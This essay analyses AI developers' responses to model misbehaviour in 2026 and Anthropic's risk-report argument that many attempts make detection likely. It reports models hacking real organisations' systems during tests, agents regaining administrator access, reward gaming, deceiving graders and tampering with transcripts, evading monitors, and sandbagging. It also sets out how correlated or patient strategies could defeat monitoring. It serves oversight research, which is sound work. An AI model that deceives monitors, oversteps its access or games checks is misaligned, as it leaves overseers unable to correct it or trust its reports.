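Astra wasn't involved in the Hugging Face attack, but the agents that regained administrator access to OpenAI's systems afterward, on July 19, ran on an unreleased model from the Astra family that had been through different later training. OpenAI extended its shutdown of IM1 to models derived from it, yet released Astra six weeks after the related model had misbehaved. The one-try claim refers to withdrawing "the model", but developers partly choose which versions count as the same model.

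OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misconduct as Sol, the model it replaced, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks. It also reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor. When researchers told Astra to evade the monitors during sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. People may therefore be slower to notice when Astra misbehaves.

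### Anthropic's hacking tests

Anthropic discovered three incidents of its own because OpenAI had disclosed one. It began searching old test records on July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and a week later published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In these tests, an outside company had told the models that they had no internet access but had left them connected by mistake, and the models attacked real organisations' systems. US congressman Casar (2026) pointed out in a letter to Anthropic that the earliest incident had gone unnoticed for about three months.

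Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 records and missed a fourth incident, from January, which the company found in August. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as severe. Anthropic later reported that the incidents involved four models: Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and an internal research model. Each run involved a single copy of a model, with no sign of coordination.

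In the assessment, the research model broke into outside accounts, then stopped when it identified them as real. But when Anthropic restarted the model from points in that run, it usually continued the attack. A developer that had seen only the original run might have wrongly expected every copy to stop.

Anthropic at first mostly changed the environment around its models. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company paused hacking tests, moved the riskiest ones to more secure systems and added a monitor that blocks escape attempts as they happen. The company also paused the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks. By August 31, the tests and most of the paused training had resumed.

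Mythos 5 stayed in use inside the company and with selected partners, whose copies run without the usual safeguards against hacking. In a simulated version of its incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still misbehaved about 30% of the time, and only people and systems that switch to them benefit from the improvement. Casar also asked what had happened to the research model and whether Anthropic would hold off on comparable training until an independent review was complete.

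In one case, Anthropic's response to bad behaviour largely fit the one-try claim. In February 2026, during the training of Mythos Preview, staff noticed that the model was gaming its rewards and addressing notes to a "reviewer" that nobody had mentioned. They discarded three days of training, went back to a version from before the model had learned this behaviour, and changed the tasks that had taught it. This was fairly easy because no customer depended on the model yet and an earlier version was available.

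In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the tasks. It says human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some of its automated warnings as false alarms, which left flawed tasks in training for longer.

### Model 2 was not a withdrawal

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, published two weeks after the company disclosed its incidents, describes an unreleased model, "Model 2", that is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Anthropic told Axios, for *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), that Model 2 is one of many exploratory versions it trains with no intention of releasing. The company's stated reason for not releasing the model was therefore not that it had caught it misbehaving.

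The blogger thezvi (2026) suggests other possible reasons in *Anthropic Risk Report*: Model 2 might be too specialised for the public, too dangerous, or likely to help competitors catch up. None of these guesses involves a caught copy. Anthropic describes the research model in the hacking incident as roughly equal to Mythos 5, so it doesn't sound like Model 2.

Copies of Model 2 still run internally even though it has not been released. Staff use it heavily for programming, long autonomous tasks and generating data. Some of the routes to catastrophe that Anthropic worries about, such as adding hidden material to a later model's training data, start from this kind of internal work. An unreleased model can therefore have more opportunities to take these routes than one on public sale.

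### GPT-4o and Grok

Developers have moved much faster when the misbehaviour was public. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, extremely flattering. Users posted examples of it praising terrible ideas and encouraging people's anger and doubts. OpenAI changed the system prompt on April 27 and the next day began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

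This case also began with a warning that people inside the company discounted. The company later explained that some of its expert testers had thought the new version seemed slightly off. It had gone ahead because a user trial and its measurements, which did not cover flattery, had looked good.

The rollback changed the weights for every user, but the version it restored was also prone to flattery. OpenAI planned to retire GPT-4o in August 2025 but kept it for paying customers after they protested. It removed the model in February 2026, when *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026) reported that GPT-4o still had the highest sycophancy score of the company's models. Customers who are attached to a model can evidently delay its withdrawal, even when a newer one is available.

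Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, began praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler" on July 8, 2025. xAI turned off Grok's text replies that day. The company blamed new instructions for Grok not to worry about offending people and to match the tone of the posts it was answering. It removed the instructions, which had been active for 16 hours, and said the underlying language model was not the cause.

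The new instructions may have triggered the behavior, but the model's weights determined how it responded to them. Within days, xAI released Grok 4, and some users who asked its surname got the answer "Hitler". According to xAI, the model had searched the web for an answer and found jokes about the earlier episode. In effect, earlier copies had influenced later ones through the public internet, even though they shared no memory. xAI again changed the prompt to fix the problem.

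### Two fleets of identical machines

Regulators have faced a similar decision with vehicles that share a design. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the impact as a side collision and began pulling the car over, dragging her about 20 feet. Every Cruise car ran the same software. California suspended the company's driverless permits on October 24, Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide two days later, and in November it recalled the software in all 950 of its cars.

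Cruise's whole fleet was withdrawn after that one collision, but there were other reasons too. California had already made Cruise halve its San Francisco fleet in August, after a crash with a fire engine. The state also accused the company of omitting from its first account that the car had dragged a pedestrian. Regulators have more reason to suspend a whole fleet when they can't trust the company's reports.

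The Boeing 737 MAX had a defect at least as dangerous, and it flew for much longer. On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight triggered software that repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the crash killed 189 people. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reminded pilots how to respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. An internal FAA analysis that December estimated the uncorrected design could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in the same way, killing 157. China grounded the aircraft the next day, and the FAA followed on March 13, after most other countries.

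| Case | Who or what revealed the problem | Time from first sign to withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Grok's replies on X | Public posts | Less than a day |
| GPT-4o update | Public complaints | 3 days |
| Cruise robotaxis | A collision | 22 days |
| IM1 | OpenAI staff | About 8 weeks |
| Boeing 737 MAX | A crash | About 19 weeks |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Mythos 5 | Reviews of old records | No withdrawal |

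These cases are too few to establish a rule, but their differences suggest what matters. After the first 737 MAX crash, people could still blame the airline's maintenance or the pilots, but the second made a shared cause hard to deny. Similarly, OpenAI's staff could blame a faulty internal service in early July. The cost of a shutdown also matters. Cruise ran a small, loss-making service in cities full of other taxis, whereas grounding the 737 MAX disrupted airlines worldwide.

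Like the 737 MAX, a leading AI model has many customers and a lot of money depending on it, but like the robotaxis, it is easy to stop remotely. Unlike an airline, a developer can often bring back an older version within a day, provided that version doesn't have the same fault.

### Legal powers to require withdrawal

Under Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it where that is "necessary and appropriate". The Commission can fine a provider that doesn't comply up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It has had these powers since August 2, 2026. It can also evaluate a model itself, and accept binding commitments from the provider instead of ordering a withdrawal.

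The power covers models on the EU market, so it would not stop copies that run elsewhere or weights that people have already downloaded. It may not cover purely internal models either. The Act's preamble excludes a model that its developer uses only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and that don't affect people's rights. IM1 might have fallen under that exclusion until its agents broke into other companies' systems. Model 2 is a harder case, because its code and data may end up in Anthropic's products.

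The Next Web's *Fable 5 was beating GPT 5.5 on every major benchmark* reports that a US export-control directive forced Claude Fable 5 offline after three days on the market. Customers had it back by the end of August. The order was about exports, so it is not a precedent for withdrawing a misaligned model, but it shows that a government can make a developer take an entire leading model offline quickly.

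### Missing cases

These cases include only attempts that someone caught and made public, and Anthropic's nearly went unreported. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, Anthropic and Meta reported hacking by their own models only after OpenAI had done so. A company that never searched its old records would have had nothing to report.

Searching doesn't always work, either. Anthropic tested its newer sabotage and recklessness monitors on the incidents it had found. They missed the one involving Mythos 5 because the model's written reasoning led them to treat the systems under attack as simulated. Any other copy that reasoned the same way would probably have got past them too.

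Because of missing cases, the public record overstates how often people catch misconduct and may understate how often developers change the weights after catching it. If a company catches a bad habit in training, goes back to an earlier version and releases a better model, outsiders usually hear nothing about it. Anthropic disclosed its February rollback six months later, in a post about other incidents.

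None of the public cases involved a model openly trying to take power. A developer might respond to that far more forcefully than to cheating on a test, or might be slow to believe it was happening.

### Whether the next warning will be as clear

Cotra, one of the independent investigators of the July incident, thinks it may be the last clear warning before a takeover. Cotra judges that the incident was more than halfway from the reward hacking known six months earlier to a full takeover. After another jump of that size in scale, cooperation and deceptiveness, agents might try hard to keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company. Cotra expected leading models to be capable of this by about early 2027. The hidden copies could then recruit newer models and weaken the company's monitoring while governments came to depend on its systems.

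The argument depends mostly on concealment. The July agents were trying to fool an automated grader, and Cotra thinks they could easily have hidden better from people if that had been their aim. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators studied, an agent had pretended to run one command while running another. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use, while Cotra says that tampering altered the investigators' own transcripts in places. The two statements may refer to different logs. Still, a developer that can't trust its records may not recognise the next incident.

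There are good reasons to expect a stronger response next time. OpenAI accepted a costly pause, and its new rule makes it harder to dismiss an alarm. METR is investigating Anthropic's incidents, Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, and the European Commission has new powers. Anthropic has also called for a verifiable way for companies to slow down together, which would make each company less afraid of losing ground to rivals if it withdrew a model.

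Most of these measures help only if people notice the next incident, so they don't fully address Cotra's concern. The monitoring does, but its value depends on whether future models can evade it. Astra could sometimes evade monitoring when researchers told it to, though OpenAI has not reported it doing so on its own.

The next jump is also far from certain. "More than half of the way" is one investigator's impression, not based on a measured scale, and models' dispositions may not keep getting worse as their abilities grow. Astra is a much better hacker than Sol, yet it never targeted the surrounding systems in the test where Sol did so more than half the time. That result counts against Cotra's forecast unless Astra behaved well because it recognised the test.

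## Developers' risk assessments: whether many attempts make one detection likely

A developer has to decide whether a model is safe enough to run before it has caught the model doing anything wrong. Anthropic publishes its reasoning in periodic reports, and in the latest it treats repeated attempts as a source of protection because they make at least one detection more likely.

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* covers Claude Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2. It makes the four-step argument mentioned at the outset: a model inclined to cause harm would probably try many times, often where the company monitors, so somebody would probably notice at least one attempt, and the company could then limit the harm. On this reasoning, Anthropic could miss nearly every attempt and still limit the harm if it noticed one.

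### What the argument covers

Anthropic applies the argument only to harm from its internal use of its models, and only if it could still reverse that harm. The misalignment must also be a kind that Anthropic already knows about or one that appears only in particular contexts.

Reversibility matters because the first attempt may go unnoticed. If a copy hides a flaw in some code in March and an engineer notices a similar attempt in May, the company can then look for other hidden flaws and remove them. But if a copy had sent its weights to an outside computer in March, detecting another attempt in May would not recover them. Anthropic argues separately that the most likely routes to irreversible harm are a model escaping with its weights or running unnoticed inside the company, and that people would probably stop either one before it led to a catastrophe. The blogger thezvi is not persuaded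 and sees no reason to assume that an escape by Model 2 would be mild.

Anthropic also leaves out diffuse sandbagging, in which a model does slightly worse work than it could on many pieces of safety research. The model would do this many times, but each instance would look like an ordinary mediocre answer, so noticing one might not reveal much. Anthropic argues separately that sandbagging is unlikely to cause a catastrophe and that the company might catch it anyway. thezvi agrees that people would probably catch deliberate sandbagging over time, but is less sure they would catch a model that simply lacks motivation.

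Anthropic considers catastrophic harm from customers' use less likely than catastrophic harm from its own use. It is also less confident that it would stop harm from customers' use, and says it is only "somewhat likely" to do so.

### The evidence for each step

A model that could pick its moment, hide its reasoning and disguise its actions might need only one attempt. Anthropic calls the ability to deliberately undermine oversight a "covert capability", and judges from its tests that its models are unlikely to have strong ones. A model without them would probably have to try repeatedly and would leave traces each time. Anthropic's judgment therefore supports the claims that a model would make many attempts and that somebody would notice one. Anthropic accepts that if it is wrong about covert capabilities, many of its other claims fail too.

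How many attempts would be monitored depends on whether the copies can tell which work is monitored. If a company monitored half of its models' work, about 100 of 200 attempts would be monitored if the copies couldn't tell which half it was, but there might be none if they could.

Anthropic's recent record of noticing incidents is not encouraging, since it found its four hacking incidents only by searching old records. These happened in tests, so they fall outside the argument about internal use, but they illustrate how one mistake can hide several incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the same outside partner had built all the tests. Because the four missed incidents had a common cause, they are weaker evidence of generally poor monitoring than four unrelated ones would be, but stronger evidence that failures to notice can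 be correlated.

Developers also don't always act on a detection at once. OpenAI saw four signs of trouble before it stopped IM1. thezvi suggests that Anthropic already sees and tolerates some misconduct, such as cheating to finish a task, so a serious attempt would have to look different from the usual misconduct for staff to recognise it. If staff had a 2.5% chance of noticing each of 200 independent attempts, they would almost certainly notice at least one. If they recognised only a fifth of the attempts they noticed as serious, the chance of recognising at least one would be 63%.

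The probabilities of the steps also multiply, so if each of the four had a 90% chance of holding, given that the ones before it had held, all four would hold 66% of the time. That would not imply a 34% chance of catastrophe, because the attempts could still fail for other reasons.

### Why the report separates pervasive from context-dependent misalignment

In the August report, Anthropic defines misalignment as a property of a single computation in a given context, not of a whole model. A thousand copies could therefore perform millions of acceptable computations and three misaligned ones. Anthropic calls misalignment pervasive if it occurs over such a broad range of inputs that the company would expect to see it in training or testing, and context-dependent if it occurs under conditions narrow enough that the company could plausibly have missed it.

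If a misaligned disposition appears in one situation in ten, a hundred varied tests would almost certainly reveal it, and it would appear among thousands of working copies within minutes. If it appears in one situation in a million, 100,000 tests would have only about a 10% chance of revealing it, yet a billion sessions would include about 1,000 cases. Running many copies therefore exposes pervasive misalignment early, probably before any copy has a good opportunity to do harm. But misalignment that depends on context can stay hidden until the relevant situation arises, when the copy may already have such an opportunity.

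Anthropic divides the risk into three parts and treats each one differently.

| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's judgment | Would people prevent catastrophic harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Expected harm is low, with less confidence | Likely |

Anthropic made the judgment about known misalignment before it reviewed the transcripts of the AISI tests in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) came out in October, more than two months after the risk report.

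Anthropic measures total risk by adding up the expected harm from every misaligned computation. Expected values can be added this way whether or not copies fail together. But correlation affects Anthropic's estimate of how much of the harm people would prevent, because that depends on whether they notice some copies in time to stop the others.

thezvi doubts that the distinction is a natural one. The context that triggers misbehaviour could be the model's confidence that nobody is testing it, or the discovery that it has a lot to gain. Misalignment of that kind would be context-dependent by definition, and more dangerous than many pervasive kinds.

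### How the distinction developed

Anthropic began with a trial report in October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which concluded that the risk from the company's models of that summer was "very low, but not fully negligible". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) identifies the models as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and notes that Anthropic meant the assessment to cover future models within a stated scope. Applying the assessment to future models assumes that they resemble earlier ones, which is itself a claim about correlation. Anthropic (2025) showed METR the passages it had removed from the public version and asked whether removing them was appropriate.

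Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) found "limited context-dependent misalignment" in its models but "no dangerous coherent misaligned goals". Anthropic calls misalignment coherent when a model is working towards a goal that its developers don't want it to have. Anthropic was therefore saying that its models might sometimes misbehave in particular situations, but not in pursuit of a steady goal.

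Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April for Claude Mythos Preview, gives the fullest account of how context-dependent misalignment arises. One source is the initial training on text, which can leave a bad habit that later training doesn't fully remove. Anthropic believes this is why its models resorted to blackmail in tests. Another is unbalanced training data, in which each example looks harmless but the model learns something unintended from the set as a whole. Neither is easy to find by inspecting the later training data, because no single example shows the misbehaviour.

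Anthropic saw no reason to expect such habits to be strategic, covert or consistent across contexts, so it did not expect them to cause significant harm at current capability levels. It worried mainly that a situation that reliably triggers the misbehaviour might also happen to be a good opportunity for it. It expected this to be rare but possible. thezvi's objection applies here too, since a model that misbehaves because it sees an opportunity does not depend on such a coincidence.

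The April update also has a section on what limits the spread of complex plans and context-dependent misalignment. Anthropic placed it with the evidence on monitoring and security, in the half of its assessment that covers whether attempts would succeed. The other half covers whether the model would make them. Limits on spread are important to the many-attempts argument because a single misbehaving copy can do little if its plan ends with its session. Three months after the update, the message board at OpenAI showed that copies can get around that limit.

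By August, Anthropic was contrasting context-dependent misalignment with pervasive misalignment instead of coherent misalignment, and treating coherence as a separate property. This is an improvement because the earlier contrast made it easy to overlook that a model could pursue power coherently but act on that aim only in one rare situation.

Anthropic also raised its overall rating from "very low" to "low". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) attributes the change to the recent hacking incidents. The company thought its arguments would probably still support "very low" but chose the higher rating because it had become less certain. It changed its rating for February to "low" as well.

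### Two hundred attempts

Suppose copies make 200 attempts and people have a 2.5% chance of noticing each one. If the attempts are independent, people have a 0.975^200, or about 0.6%, chance of missing them all, and so a 99.4% chance of noticing at least one. If the attempts share an unknown detection rate, the beta-binomial formula used earlier for successes also applies to detections. The table keeps the average rate at 2.5%.

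| Correlation between detections (illustrative) | At least one of 200 noticed | At least one of 2,000 noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.4% | almost 100% |
| 0.01 | 94% | 99.95% |
| 0.1 | 51% | 71% |
| 0.5 | 14% | 19% |
| 1 | 2.5% | 2.5% |

A correlation of 0.1 between detections lowers the chance of catching at least one of the 200 attempts from 99.4% to roughly 50%. Getting back to 99.4% would take tens of billions of attempts, because with this correlation there is about a 37% chance that the shared detection rate is below one in 1,000. At a rate that low, people would probably miss all 200 attempts.

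Detections can be this correlated even if the copies don't communicate. Suppose there are ten kinds of attempt, and monitoring detects a quarter of the attempts of one kind and none of the other nine. The average detection rate is again 2.5%. If each of 200 copies picks a kind at random, the chance of detecting at least one attempt is 99.4%. If all 200 settle on the same kind, which is equally likely to be any of the ten, the chance is 10%. Anthropic's game-building experiment showed that copies of one model do tend to have the same ideas.

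The same statistical model helps explain why Anthropic relies less on mitigation for unknown pervasive misalignment. An AI with that problem would already have misbehaved across a wide range of work without anybody noticing, which is itself evidence of a blind spot. With a correlation of 0.1, going unnoticed 200 times should lower the estimated chance of noticing the next attempt from 2.5% to about 0.1%. The chance of noticing at least one of the next 200 would be only 14%. thezvi therefore thinks even "somewhat likely" is too optimistic for this case.

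Detection also has to come early enough. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success and a 2.5% chance of detection, and the first detection stops every copy, there is about a 29% chance that a copy succeeds before any is detected. That risk is tolerable if the company can undo what the successful copy did, so Anthropic had good reason to limit the argument to reversible harm.

### A model that waits for one good moment

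The many-attempts argument gives no protection against a model that makes only one attempt. In the illustration, the chance of detection would be 2.5%.

In April, Anthropic accepted that a coherently misaligned model might decide that the risk of getting caught was too great, and so might do nothing, or act only in ways that would go unnoticed for many months. The model's good record would then be insufficient evidence that it was aligned. Anthropic argued that models no more capable than Claude Opus 4.6 were very unlikely to arrive at such a strategy without some failures along the way. A model learning to be patient would presumably act too soon at first, and people would notice. The company was also somewhat reassured by limited research into the models' internal workings.

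This is a reasonable answer for the models it covers. Anthropic gave it less weight for Mythos Preview because the jump in ability from Opus 4.6 was larger than the jumps between earlier releases. Anthropic had also tried training models to be misaligned and found that small changes to its normal training did not readily produce coherent or subtle misalignment, but those models were much weaker. By August, Anthropic was less confident in this kind of evidence because of the attack on Hugging Face.

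thezvi describes how the intermediate failures might never come. A model attempts a harmful strategy either because the strategy might work or because the model isn't clever enough to see that it won't. As models improve, they should stop making hopeless attempts, and they may not start making promising ones until well after they become able to. Observers would see misconduct fall in the meantime, and could easily take this for better alignment. Anthropic lists among the limitations of its August report that models' abilities and inclinations might change suddenly as they grow.

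Waiting is harder with many copies because every copy has to wait. Suppose that 1,000 copies each have a 0.5% chance of acting too soon. About five would do so on average, and there is a 99% chance that at least one would. But if people notice only 2.5% of attempts, the chance that they notice any of these early ones is about 12%. Occasional early attempts would therefore not be enough to make detection likely. Copies would have to act too soon fairly often, or their early attempts would have to be much easier to notice than the rest, which is plausible for badly timed attempts.

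### Many attempts from one trigger

Anderson considers the August report generally thoughtful and its assessment of present risk broadly reasonable, but he thinks Anthropic underestimates the risk of very widespread correlated failures where they would do the most harm. He also expects that many of the company's arguments will no longer hold as models become more capable, especially if developers train them in groups more often.

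He is concerned about the "sudden turns" he warned of after the July incident, rather than the patient model. Such turns need no hidden plan. His extreme example is a takeover attempt by all the agents working in a developer's shared codebase. A safety argument that relies on the model having no steady harmful goal would not rule out such an attempt.

In such a case, the copies would make many attempts, many of them under monitoring, and people might well notice one. The argument would fail at the last step because people would have little time to respond, as with the simultaneous attempts in the earlier arithmetic. With 200 independent attempts at once, each with a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 87%.

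Anthropic has partly answered this. It treats context-dependent misalignment as a separate risk and concedes that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. It still thinks the harm would be small, mainly because a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe by any of the eight routes it considered, and current models aren't capable enough. But the July incident suggests that many agents together may get further than one would, so the abilities of a single copy are an uncertain guide to the harm many could do. Anderson doesn't estimate how likely a widespread failure is, and he points out that the degree of correlation would depend on what caused the failure.

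### METR's review of the August report

In October, METR published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The reviewers agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but they credited this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing material withheld from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

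Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight, and they based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto the review or remove parts of it, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

METR's reason for agreeing makes the many-attempts argument mostly unnecessary. If the models can't yet carry out a catastrophic plan, their attempts will fail whether or not anyone notices. The argument becomes important once a model is capable enough to succeed, and it then depends on the monitoring that METR found weaker than it had expected. Anthropic made a similar admission in April about errors it had found in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It did not think the errors posed significant risks with Mythos Preview, but said the same rigour would be insufficient for more capable models.
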